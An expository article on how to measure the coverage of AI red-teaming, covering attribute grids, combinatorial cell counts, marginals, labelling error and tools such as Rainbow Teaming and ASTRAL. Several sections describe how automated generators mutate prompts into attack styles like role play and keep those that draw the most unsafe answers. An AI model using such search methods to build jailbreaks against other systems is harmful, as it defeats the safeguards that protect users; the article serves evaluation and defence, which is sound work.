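# Measuring how much of an AI system's input space red-teaming has covered

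## What it means to cover an input space

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. Testers send it prompts (the messages a user would type) that might draw out something it should not produce, such as instructions for a fraud. A person or a second model then judges each response. At first, people wrote all the prompts. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the now familiar alternative to slow and costly human testers, which is to train a separate language model to write the prompts. The prompts a red team has run make up its test suite, whether people or a model wrote them.

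A red team that finds no failures has less definite evidence than one that finds a failure, and how much it has learnt depends on where it looked. A coverage figure is an attempt to quantify where it looked. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They note that red teams often miss bugs, especially when their access or resources are limited. The make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model all affect which risks are found. Clean results nevertheless influence decisions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as their main evidence.

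### Attributes and cells

Single prompts are a poor unit for counting coverage because nobody can list every possible prompt. Testers therefore describe prompts by attributes, which are properties, such as language or topic, that each take one of a few listed values. Some automated test generators already work this way. The one in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) builds each prompt from a discrete list of content, style and perturbation features. The style features include politeness and slang.

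In the example used from here on, a red team has tested an assistant with 2,000 prompts. Each prompt is described by ten attributes: topic, language, format, persona (who the user claims to be), tone, length, stated purpose, spelling, directness, and place in the conversation. Each attribute has four possible values. For language, these might be English, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili. Choosing attributes well is a separate problem, so the example takes this list as given for now.

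A cell is a combination of one value for every attribute. For example, one cell holds all the short, polite, misspelt requests about fraud written in Swahili by a self-described nurse, with the remaining attributes also fixed. Software testers call such a combination a test case. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) calls the attributes "parameters" and defines a test case as an assignment of one value to each parameter.

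The number of cells is the product of the numbers of values. Here that is 4 multiplied by itself ten times, 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. Even if no two prompts share a cell, 2,000 prompts touch 2,000 / 1,048,576 of the cells, or 0.19%. Small changes to the description move this figure a good deal:

| Description of the prompts | Cells | Most that 2,000 prompts can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attributes, four values each | 1,048,576 | 0.19% |
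| One attribute gains a fifth value | 1,310,720 | 0.15% |
| An eleventh attribute, with four values | 4,194,304 | 0.048% |
| Every attribute gains a fifth value | 9,765,625 | 0.020% |

If each attribute has four values, adding a fifth value to one of them multiplies the number of combinations by 5/4, while adding another four-valued attribute multiplies it by four. The number of combinations therefore grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) gives this exponential growth as the reason exhaustive testing is impractical for fairly large systems.

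With ten attributes, an automated red team running one prompt per second could cover all of the roughly one million cells in about twelve days. With twenty attributes, which is a reasonable number for describing a conversation, the same pace would take nearly 35,000 years. If the team instead drops five of its ten attributes, only 1,024 cells remain, and the same 2,000 prompts could touch every one, even though the testing has not improved. The share of cells covered depends on both the test suite and the description of the input space, so a reported percentage is incomplete without that description.

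### Distributions, marginals and interactions

Some cells are more common than others. For example, far more people ask an assistant short questions in English than send it misspelt Swahili in the persona of a nurse. A joint distribution gives every cell a probability, and all 1,048,576 probabilities add up to one. The probability that an input is in Swahili is the sum of the probabilities of the 262,144 cells in which the language is Swahili. Calculating the same sum for each of the other three languages gives the marginal distribution of language, which is the distribution of that attribute summed over the other nine.

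Marginal distributions are much easier to estimate and test against than the joint distribution, but they do not determine it. If 2,000 prompts are split evenly across four languages and four personas, each language and each persona gets 500 prompts, but some pairings of language and persona may still get none. For example, suppose a suite is split evenly between English and Chinese, and between direct and hypothetical requests. It may contain all four combinations in equal numbers, or only direct English requests and hypothetical Chinese ones. The marginals are the same in both cases, but the second suite leaves half of the combinations untested.

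Those gaps would matter little if each attribute affected the failure rate independently, because testers could then measure the effects of language and directness separately and combine them. This doesn't work when attributes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the assistant fails on 20% of direct English requests and 20% of hypothetical Chinese ones, but never on hypothetical English or direct Chinese requests. In a test suite with equal numbers of each combination, the failure rate is 10% for each language and 10% for each kind of request. Neither attribute appears to make any difference, even though their combination determines whether the failure rate is 20% or zero.

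Real models show something close to this. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical framing. All 1,850 prompts went to five models from 2024 and 2025. Averaged over the models, the rate of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% for every form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original wording, and to fewer in each of the other four forms. But different requests failed in different forms, so 27.8% of the requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one. Testing only the original wording would have missed almost half of those requests.

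To check whether this was just chance, with five tries instead of one, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The text of the answers often changed, but the safety label stayed the same for all 370 requests. For these two models, then, safety appears to depend on the request and its form together. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not in that check, so chance may account for some of its unusually large gap.

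An interaction may involve more than two attributes, and a sparse suite is much less likely to hit a failure that depends on many of them. If a failure needs three particular values, it occupies one in every 64 cells, and a random suite of 2,000 prompts will hit it about 31 times. If it needs particular values of all ten attributes, it occupies a single cell, and the same suite has roughly a 0.19% chance of hitting it.

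### Three quantities with one name

The *share of cells* covered is the number of cells that contain at least one test divided by the total number of cells. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) uses a more general form, the proportion of valid value combinations that appear in a set, which also works for combinations of two or three attributes at a time. Some descriptions contain impossible cells, which are not valid and which testers leave out of the denominator. For example, a prompt that opens a conversation cannot refer back to an earlier answer. If half of the million cells were impossible, the largest share that 2,000 prompts could cover would double to 0.38%.

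This quantity is easy to compute because it requires no information about users or failures, but it doesn't reflect how people use the system or where it fails. A cell also counts as touched after one prompt, even if that prompt reveals little. If the assistant fails on one prompt in ten within a cell, a single test there will miss the problem nine times out of ten.

The *share of probability* is the total probability of the touched cells under a reference distribution, the distribution of prompts against which the team measures its coverage. If every cell is equally probable, this equals the share of cells touched. More often, the natural choice is the distribution of prompts in real use. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) describes the older practice behind this choice, in which testers build profiles of users' inputs to model the probability distribution of the input data.

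The choice of reference can completely change the measured coverage. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The harmful prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the real queries, on a score based on sentence meaning. Tests clustered like this provide little information about ordinary traffic. Kaur explains that if red-team prompts and user prompts come from different distributions, and nearly all use falls in a region the tests almost never reach, the model can fail throughout that region while the red team reports no failures. A clean test result therefore sets no limit on the failure rate in use unless there is some further link between the two distributions.

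Ordinary use is one useful reference, but Kaur points out that deployment also includes deliberate attacks. Kaur adds that a collection of harmful prompts may be far from everyday queries and close to what attackers send, but that no large public record of real attacks exists to check this. A team worried about attackers therefore has to choose a reference distribution largely by judgement.

Coverage can mean the share of failure types found. This is closest to what people hope a red team will deliver, but it is the hardest to compute because the denominator includes failures that nobody has seen. Hong and colleagues mean something like this when they write about covering the span of prompts that elicit unwanted responses. They found that automated red teams tend to find a few successful prompts and then repeat them. Since the full span is unknown, they reported how often the prompts succeeded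 and how much they differed from one another.

Others make the denominator finite by listing categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the red team got a result. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) counts across policy categories and, optionally, languages. It cautions that a higher score can mean a better red team or a less safe model, which is true of every measure of this type. A rise from three categories to five shows that the testers improved only if the model stayed the same. A list also can't be used to measure coverage of failures that its writers did not think of.

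Another approach is to pool all the failures anyone has found and treat the pool as the full set. Zhou and colleagues do this for their five forms. On average, one form recovers about 53% of the unsafe cases that all five reveal together, and about three forms recover 85%. They limit these figures to their own set of forms, three of which came from the same Chinese translation process. A sixth form might enlarge the pool and lower every percentage.

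A red team that stops finding new failures has not necessarily covered the input space. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) reports an experiment on AI agents in which the test budget rose from 10 cases to 100. Larger budgets exposed more unsafe behaviour at first, but the gains then levelled off. This would happen if little remained to find, but also if the test generator kept producing variations on the same ideas. Statistical estimates of what remains unseen can help here, though they rely on assumptions of their own.

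"Coverage" has other uses too, and the denominator usually distinguishes them. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) lists 56 safety claims from two system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's testing. Prompts can test 29 of these claims, and 17 of the 29 have at least one matching prompt in a public benchmark, so coverage is 59% of the testable claims, or 30% of all 56. *AgentAssay* (2026) takes the geometric mean of five coverage ratios, so the total is zero if any ratio is zero. One of these ratios is the share of intended models that the team has tested.

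### How far the three can diverge

Suppose 1,000 of the example's cells account for 90% of real use. One team puts two prompts into each of these cells and none anywhere else. A second team picks 2,000 different cells at random from the full million. On average, its suite includes two of the 1,000 common cells.

In this example, the assistant also has ten types of failure, and it fails whenever a prompt lands in an affected cell. Four types occur only among the common cells, each in ten of them. The other six each need a particular combination of three values that never appears in the common cells. The first team finds the first four types but cannot find the other six. The second team tests each of the six combinations with about 31 prompts and finds all six types, but it has only about a 2% chance of finding any given one of the first four.

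| Suite | Share of cells | Share of use | Failure types most likely found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts in each common cell | 0.095% | 90% | 4 of 10 |
| 2,000 cells at random | 0.19% | about 0.19% | 6 of 10 |

The second suite covers twice as many cells as the first but less than a four-hundredth of the use, and it finds more kinds of failure. The first is still the better choice for someone who cares about the typical user. If the failures were in different cells, the first suite could find more kinds of failure than the second, even with the same cell counts and shares of use.

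The numbers are invented, but coverage is also only loosely connected to failures found in real testing. *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (2023) reviewed coverage measures for AI systems, most of which require access to the model's internals, and found that studies had not consistently linked them to the ability to detect bugs. Diversity among prompts is not a reliable substitute for coverage either. Hong and colleagues found that making a red-team model's output more diverse raised its coverage only minimally, because a few very different prompts can score as diverse while most of the effective ones remain untried.

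## Describing prompts by attributes

Before a prompt can count towards a cell, someone has to turn its text into a row of attribute values. Suppose the red team in the running example opens a conversation with this message: "Hi, im a nurse and my patients keep getting fake charity calls. Could you list what the callers usualy say? Its for a leaflet, thanks." Its row might look like this:

| Attribute | Possible values | This prompt |
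|---|---|---|
| Topic | fraud, weapons, self-harm, privacy | fraud |
| Language | English, Chinese, Arabic, Swahili | English |
| Format of the answer | list, letter, story, rewrite of an earlier answer | list |
| Persona | none, nurse, student, police officer | nurse |
| Tone | polite, neutral, pleading, hostile | polite |
| Length | short, medium, long, very long | short |
| Stated purpose | none, education, work, fiction | education |
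| Spelling | correct, misspelt, phonetic, disguised with symbols | misspelt |
| Directness | direct, hypothetical, hinted, refers back to an earlier answer | direct |
| Place in the conversation | first message, second, third to fifth, later | first message |

The ten values together identify one of the 1,048,576 cells. Most of the values are easy to determine, but some require judgement. A leaflet for patients could count as education or as work, and a labeller who chose "work" would put the same message in a different cell.

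### Where the attributes come from

People who know the system can write the list of attributes. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for an in-car assistant that recommends restaurants and other venues. Style attributes, such as politeness and slang, came from real user interactions and discussions with experts at BMW. Content attributes, such as cuisine and price, came from a database of venues. The 13 attributes have 11,664,000 combinations.

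For a separate test of unsafe answers, the same team used 13 harm categories from a published benchmark and style attributes from ASTRAL, an earlier tool that works through a grid of a few attributes. Using an existing risk taxonomy saves work and makes results easier to compare between teams. But a taxonomy of harms covers little of how people word their requests, so the style attributes have to come from another source.

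A language model can also extract attributes from queries. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a group of queries with a list of short sentences, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They used pairs of queries and descriptions to train one model to write new descriptions and another to write queries that fit them. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SURF, a search tool that draws its attributes from a training dataset instead. Extraction can pick up properties that no expert would have listed. However, the set of possible sentences is open-ended, and measuring coverage as a share of cells requires a fixed number of cells. Someone still has to decide that "in Chinese" and "in Russian" are two values of one attribute, and what the attribute's other values are.

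The quickest way to get the values is to ask a model for them. In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) at Google did this for a hypothetical writing application with users around the world. They asked for 100 dangerous or illegal activities, 100 kinds of text, and the world regions defined by the United Nations. They call human review of such lists critical in real use but skipped it for the demonstration, and the lists contain errors. "Kidnapping" and "kidnappings" are separate entries, "circuses" and "landfills" are listed as dangerous or illegal activities, and one of the kinds of text is a sentence in which the model introduces more examples. Each of these errors adds duplicate or meaningless cells to the denominator.

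*ASTRA* (2025) reports the same problem when a model is asked for a "top 100", which returns repeated and invented entries. It therefore has the model cover one aspect at a time. For an email assistant, the model lists safety problems related to privacy, then those related to third-party integrations, and so on.

### The input parameter model

In combinatorial testing, the branch of software testing that deals with combinations of settings, this kind of description is called an input parameter model. It consists of the attributes, a finite set of values for each, and constraints that exclude combinations that cannot occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. One constraint is that Internet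 Explorer on Linux cannot go with a local network. This removes two combinations, one for each database, and leaves 34.

The running example already has the rule that an opening message cannot refer back to an earlier answer. A second rule is that a request to rewrite an earlier answer must refer back to it. Together they imply a third, that a request for a rewrite cannot open the conversation. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, work out implied constraints like this one before they look for a test suite.

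Format, directness and place have 64 possible combinations, and the rules allow 48 of them. This removes a quarter of all cells, leaving 786,432. The largest share of cells that 2,000 prompts can cover therefore rises from 0.19% to 0.25%.

The rules also reduce the number of possible value pairs. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720 value pairs. The two written rules forbid four of these and the implied rule forbids a fifth, so 715 can occur. A team that overlooked the implied rule would use 716 as its denominator, could never reach 100%, and might waste time trying to write a prompt for the impossible pair.

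Constraints should exclude only combinations of attributes that cannot occur, but it is sometimes hard to tell which those are. Sorokin and colleagues uncontroversially drop the cuisine attribute when the user wants a car repair shop. They also suggest that a constraint could keep polite wording apart from very directive wording, but a real user might well write "Please just shut up and find me a garage." Excluding that combination removes it from the denominator, so the coverage figure rises because testers skipped something users might write. Sorokin and colleagues imposed no constraints in their safety tests because they saw no clear conflicts that they could remove without introducing bias.

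Incompatibilities pile up as descriptions get longer. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined 36 kinds of writing instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter or using an exact number of paragraphs. About 32% of the combinations of four were impossible to satisfy, and about 98% of the combinations of twelve. Only some 24 million of the 1.25 billion sets of twelve were compatible. Attributes of prompts probably conflict less often than these instructions, but multiplying the numbers of values together can still give a denominator that is much too large. (The running example keeps its full 1,048,576 cells from here on, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

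### Differences that the attributes miss

Even a correct row leaves out most of the prompt. A second nurse might ask, just as politely and with the same spelling mistakes, for a list of phrases that get pensioners to read out their card numbers, "for a leaflet". This message would have the same ten values as the first nurse's, even though the first asks for help warning victims and the second asks for something a fraudster could use.

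Rahn and colleagues show how much a model's answers can vary among queries that fit the same description. In one of their categories, queries ask for prison survival tools with brief descriptions, in a specified format such as a numbered list. They print three such queries that were sent to GPT-4.1 Mini. Two of the answers included improvised weapons, and the third recommended mental resilience and trustworthy relationships. A team that tried only one query from this category could have recorded either a failure or a pass.

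Narrower values reduce the problem. Sorokin and colleagues split some of ASTRAL's values into narrower ones, and their slang attribute distinguishes formal, neutral and slangy wording. But every split adds cells, and each new cell still holds many different prompts.

An unlisted attribute is a bigger problem, because no later calculation can reveal that it is missing. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, found a good example in 16,447 requests for advice from public chat logs. A language model tagged details of each request, such as how specific it was and how many alternatives it named. Factor analysis, which finds measurements that vary together, reduced these details to six dimensions of wording. Clustering then sorted the requests into six styles.

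In the largest of the logs, about one request in six was long but contained little information. Models gave these requests shorter, vaguer answers without asking what the user meant. The pattern held within every topic group and length range. A test suite could therefore cover the full range of topics and lengths and still miss this pattern if all its prompts were well specified.

Suppose the attribute missing from the running example has four values. A suite with one prompt in each of the 1,048,576 listed cells would have 100% measured coverage, but it would cover only a quarter of the 4,194,304 cells that result from adding the attribute. If every prompt had the same value of that attribute, the other three values would be untested.

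Baek and colleagues studied only English first messages, and the association they found doesn't show that the wording caused the poor answers. For measuring coverage, the association is enough to justify a new attribute. The attribute was hard to discover, but it takes little work to add because a single measured feature separates the affected requests from the rest fairly well.

Personas were once left out in a similar way. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) added them to an automated method that already varied the risk category and the style of attack, and the success rate and diversity of the prompts both changed. Instructions to red-teamers can leave similar gaps. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares such instructions for human and automated teams.

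### Labelling errors

Suppose each of the ten labels is right 95% of the time, and errors on different attributes are independent. Then all ten are right for 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 of the prompts, so about 1,200 of the 2,000 prompts are assigned to the correct cell. Without independence, the share could range from 50%, if no prompt has more than one wrong label, to 95%, if all the errors fall on the same prompts.

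Published checks of language models as labellers mostly fall short of 95%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compares model labels with human ones for about 50 conversations in each of four countries. One of its classifiers sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use, with an accuracy that ranges from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) checks labels of what users wanted in 1,600 chat sessions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) checks labels such as sentiment and urgency in messages to Alibaba's customer service. Baek and colleagues had a model sort requests into 25 topics. The last column below shows what would happen if all ten labels in the running example were as accurate as these, with independent errors:

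| Label | Match with human labels | All ten labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Work, coursework or personal (*How People Use ChatGPT*) | 88% | 28% |
| Sentiment, urgency and others (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*) | over 85% | over 19% |
| What the user wants (*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*) | 83.9% | 17% |
| Topic, 25 values (Baek and colleagues) | 58–60% | under 1% |

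The last column is probably too pessimistic. Language and length are much easier to label than intent, and four topics are easier to tell apart than 25. Errors also tend to fall on the same prompts. In the study of chat sessions, most disagreements were about opening messages that were brief or ambiguous, or had several purposes, and such a message may well get several wrong labels.

Some disagreements arise because the definition of an attribute is unclear. The two people who labelled topics for Baek and colleagues agreed on only 73% of them. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether 300 conversations had been "completed" and agreed on 62%, while a model's labels matched theirs in 52% and 39% of cases. Many of the human disagreements concerned conversations with no concrete task, such as a user who just writes "Hi", where the definition doesn't settle the answer. The sample contained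 equal numbers of conversations with each model label, and the estimated match for ordinary traffic is higher, at 72% and 81%. Accuracy on everyday conversations may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on a red team's unusual prompts.

Wrong labels can also make coverage look better than it is. If all 2,000 prompts belonged to one cell, and each label were independently wrong 5% of the time, with the three wrong values equally likely, the errors would scatter prompts into neighbouring cells. The suite would then appear to touch about 180 cells instead of one.

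Rare values are especially easy to overcount. A second classifier in *How People Use ChatGPT* has a label for messages in which users express something instead of asking a question or requesting a task. Only 35% of the conversations given that label fit it. A team should check the accuracy of each label, but it should also check complete rows by hand for a random sample of prompts, because errors within a row compound in ways that are hard to predict.

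### Asking for a combination and getting it

A team can also choose a cell first and have a language model write a prompt for it. Sorokin and colleagues give the example of a row with the values bar, Italian, rated 4, polite and no perturbation, which their generator turned into "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

AART combines its lists in a similar way. For each dangerous activity, Radharapu and colleagues ran the generator twice, each time with three randomly chosen kinds of text and three randomly chosen regions. The generator labeled each prompt it wrote and explained how the prompt fitted the request. This produced 3,269 prompts that were already labeled, which saves a lot of work. But a generator's labels may only repeat what it was asked for, so someone has to check them against the text.

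Radharapu and colleagues read 120 of the prompts. The activity was present in 99.2%, the region in 96.7%, and a plausible kind of text in 85.0%. If these omissions were independent, about 82% of the prompts would have all three. Many of the faulty prompts began with "how to get away with" and did not specify a kind of text.

Automatic checks can be less reliable than the generator. When Radharapu and colleagues searched all the prompts for keywords from their lists, they found only 0.38 matches per prompt for activities, 0.41 for regions and 0.15 for kinds of text. The search did not count a prompt about Rome as one about Southern Europe, for example. It still revealed an imbalance, with five regions accounting for 53.4% of the regions it found.

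Sorokin and colleagues had two outside experts review 50 generated requests, and the experts judged 93.5% of them valid on average. The researchers acknowledge that the generator sometimes misses the intended values. They still use the requested values to guide their search, so any coverage figure computed from those values would count some combinations that no prompt contained.

The more values a team requests in a prompt, the more likely it is that the model will miss one. Vasileva measured this with 15 models, checking every instruction with fixed rules rather than a model judge. Given a single instruction, the models followed it 70.7% of the time. Given eight, they followed each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures on different instructions were nearly independent. (If every instruction had a 41% chance of being followed, independence would predict less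 than 0.1% for all eight, but 41% is an average over strong and weak models and easy and hard instructions.) Keeping the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more instructions before performance dropped sharply.

Writing politely in English is easier than writing without the letter "e", so a prompt generator should do better than this. The method of checking also works well for some attributes. A program can verify a prompt's length and place in the conversation, and usually its language, but a reader has to judge its tone, persona and purpose.

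The safest approach is to label the finished text and count the prompt in the cell that matches those labels. If the team discards prompts that miss their target cell, it should also record the cells for which the generator never produced a prompt that fit. Otherwise the suite will fill up with combinations that are easy to write.

### Revising the list

Testing also exposes faults in the list of attributes. When text fits none of the values, labellers put it under the wrong one. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) added a catch-all category for users' remarks about the chatbot's answers, which had often been mislabelled in early trials. A catch-all keeps such text out of the other values, but it also collects prompts that have little in common, so one that keeps growing probably needs to be split.

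Radharapu and colleagues recommend that teams edit the lists between rounds, change how often the generator samples each value, and rewrite its instructions. Patterns in earlier failures can suggest what to add. In the running example, if some prompts in a cell fail and others pass, the team can read them side by side to look for a property that separates the two groups.

In *CART* (2026), the generator receives a taxonomy, the current state of testing and an instruction to vary its prompts in every round. For instance, it may reuse a recent job role or type of document only if it changes several other things. This feedback spreads the tests over the taxonomy, but someone still has to add any missing attributes.

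Removing an attribute is riskier than adding one, because an attribute that seems to make no difference may still interact with another. Any change to the list changes the denominator of the coverage measure. To compare coverage before and after a revision, the team has to relabel the old prompts under the new list, which it can do only if it has kept their full text.

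## Grids over a few attributes

The easiest way to summarise a test suite is to keep two or three of its attributes and count the tests for each combination of their values. In the running example, topic and language form a grid of 4 × 4 = 16 boxes, so the 2,000 prompts average 125 per box. (A box fixes only the attributes in the grid, whereas a cell fixes all ten.) Each further attribute spreads the same prompts more thinly:

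| Attributes in the grid | Boxes | Prompts per box, on average | Cells inside each box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 500 | 262,144 |
| 2 | 16 | 125 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 64 | 31 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.002 | 1 |

Sixteen boxes are easy to fill, and a full grid means the team has tried every topic in every language. But the 125 prompts in each box cover at most 0.19% of its 65,536 cells, the same share as for the whole input space.

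The eight attributes outside the grid still affect the results. Suppose the assistant fails on 20% of misspelt prompts and on no others. If a tester misspells every Swahili prompt about fraud, that box will show a failure rate of about 20%, even though neither the topic nor the language matters. If the team instead picks the spelling at random, with equal chances for its four values, the expected failure rate is 5% in every box. Randomising the other attributes makes the boxes comparable, but it hides the effect of spelling in the average. The team can find that effect later only if it has kept all ten labels for each prompt.

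### One attack per box

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential grid for language models that crosses ten categories of risk, such as self-harm, with ten styles of attack, such as role play. The program stores at most one prompt in each of the 100 boxes. In each round it picks a stored prompt at random and chooses another box as the target, favouring boxes whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target's risk category, then rewrites it again to fit the attack style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise the model under test answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the one drawn by the prompt already in the box. The program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

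After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from two Llama models, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024. The search keeps the worst prompt it finds for each box, so these percentages are not failure rates for typical prompts. A success shows that a box contains at least one failure, but not how common failures are there. The verdict on a single box is also uncertain, since GPT-4's safety judgements on 100 sample answers agreed with human ones 81% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 83% of the time.

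Samvelyan and colleagues define coverage as the percentage of boxes that are not empty. They report it for a second experiment, in which the program searched for trivia questions that a model would get wrong, using a grid of topic, question word and length. The program covered 97% of the grid. A version that wrote every question from scratch covered 90%, and most of its empty boxes were for short questions. A box counts as covered even if the model answers its question correctly, so coverage does not measure how often the program succeeded.

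A full grid can still contain many near-copies of the same prompt, because the categories overlap. For instance, a role-play request about a con artist might fit both fraud and criminal planning. When the researchers removed the similarity check, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the program reused its best prompts across many boxes. A standard compression program could shrink the normal archive's text to about a third of its size, and the unchecked archive's text to about a sixth. Measuring only the share of occupied boxes would have missed this difference.

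Another of their experiments shows how little a full grid guarantees. They filled the grid 15 separate times with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the resulting archives, and tested it on the other three, which held 300 prompts, three for each box. The failure rate was 0.3%, down from 92% before the training. They then ran the whole search again on the retrained model, and 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. Both tests covered the same boxes, but the second searched for new prompts within them.

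Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to set the categories in advance, and that the size of the grid limits how many prompts the method can return. They suggest adding categories or storing several prompts per box. Storing several prompts would also let testers estimate a failure rate, provided the program did not keep only the most harmful ones.

### Several prompts per box

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) used three attributes: 14 safety categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, such as citing an expert. This gives 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 boxes. A language model wrote three prompts for each box, making 1,260, and the researchers sent them to seven models. The most effective version of the tool, which also searched recent news for material, drew 1,126 unsafe answers out of 8,820 (12.8%).

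The researchers compared ASTRAL with 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, an existing collection, using 90 from each safety category. ASTRAL found nearly twice as many failures overall, although its best version found only 22% more on Llama 3 and 31% more on Vicuna. The comparison doesn't establish that the grid caused the gain, because ASTRAL's generator could also draw on 20 prompts per category that had already produced unsafe answers, and every version the researchers tested used the same grid.

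Three prompts are too few to estimate a box's failure rate. If the true rate is 10%, all three prompts will pass 73% of the time. The judge, GPT-3.5, also wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe answers as unsafe in a separate check. At that rate, roughly 190 of the 1,126 reported failures would be false alarms, and each one could raise a box's measured failure rate from zero to a third.

Ugarte and colleagues report failures separately by style, technique and category, with 210 prompts per style, 252 per technique and 90 per category. Role play was the most effective style against five of the seven models. Prompts about child abuse and discrimination caused relatively few failures, and no persuasion technique stood out. These totals are much steadier than results for single boxes would be, though each comes from one run. They also don't show whether some technique works well only in a particular style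 or category, which was one reason to build the grid.

With more attributes, even three prompts per box would be too many. The researchers suggest that testers could then cover only the combinations of two or three attributes at a time, which is called t-way coverage.

### Setting a target for each box

Engineers who verify computer chips and self-driving cars use grids to decide what to test next. They set a target number of tests for each box and calculate a coverage grade by dividing the number of tests run by the target. They record the failure rate alongside this grade. They usually start with single attributes or pairs, choose values for the others at random, and divide boxes more finely as they learn where the problems are.

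Here is what part of such a map might look like for the running example, with invented results and a target of 125 tests in every box:

| Box | Tests | Coverage grade | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, English | 310 | 100% (capped) | 3 | 1.0% |
| Weapons, Arabic | 120 | 96% | 6 | 5.0% |
| Fraud, Swahili | 25 | 20% | 0 | 0% |

The grade for the first box stops at 100% so that extra tests there cannot make up for missing tests elsewhere. The third box has the lowest failure rate but the least evidence behind it. If the assistant failed on 11% of Swahili prompts about fraud, 25 random prompts would produce no failures about one time in twenty. The team should probably test that box next, even though it has found no failures there.

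A team might set unequal targets, such as 500 tests on weapons and 50 on privacy, if a failure on weapons would do more harm. The dimensions can also describe a situation instead of a prompt's wording. To check whether an AI agent stays honest under pressure, a team could cross the kind of temptation, such as profit or self-preservation, with the agent's role, such as chief executive or research assistant. The failure rates in such a grid are more useful for predicting accidents than for predicting attacks, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can keep sending it.

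### What marginals conceal

Many test reports give no grid at all, only a total for each value: so many prompts in Swahili, so many from a nurse. It is possible to work out exactly how much these totals reveal about a combination. If one value occurs in *a* of *n* tests and another occurs in *b*, the number of tests with both lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − *n*) and min(*a*, *b*).

The upper limit holds because the pair cannot occur more often than the rarer of its two values. The lower limit is above zero only when *a* and *b* add up to more than *n*, since the two groups of tests must then overlap. If the values of the two attributes are chosen independently of each other, the expected number of tests containing the pair is *ab*/*n*.

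Suppose 200 of the 2,000 prompts are in Swahili and 200 have the persona of a nurse, so each value occurs in 10% of the tests. The suite may contain anywhere from 0 to 200 prompts from Swahili-speaking nurses, with 20 expected under independence. The range is much narrower for common values:

| Share of tests with each value | Fewest tests with both | Expected if independent | Most tests with both |
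|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 25% | 0 | 125 | 500 |
| 60% | 400 | 720 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 1,600 | 1,620 | 1,800 |

Marginals are therefore most informative about combinations of common values, which a team is likely to have tested anyway. For two rare values, they cannot show that any prompt combined them. Assuming that attributes are independent is a poor assumption for prompts written by people, because a tester who speaks Swahili may prefer certain personas or topics. The assumption is safer when a program draws each value separately at random, as long as the finished prompts match the values drawn.

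Failure totals have the same problem. In ASTRAL's grid, each pairing of a category with a style has 15 prompts. If a model fails on 160 prompts, including 40 that use role play and 30 about drugs or weapons, it could have failed on anywhere from none to all 15 of the role-play prompts about drugs or weapons.

A set of prompts can cover every pair of attribute values equally and still miss three-quarters of the triples, as a contrived example shows. Suppose topic, language and persona each have four values, numbered 0 to 3. The team writes 125 prompts for each combination of topic and language, and always sets the persona to the remainder when the sum of those two numbers is divided by four. Every box in the three two-attribute grids then holds exactly 125 prompts, but only 16 of the 64 combinations of topic, language and persona occur.

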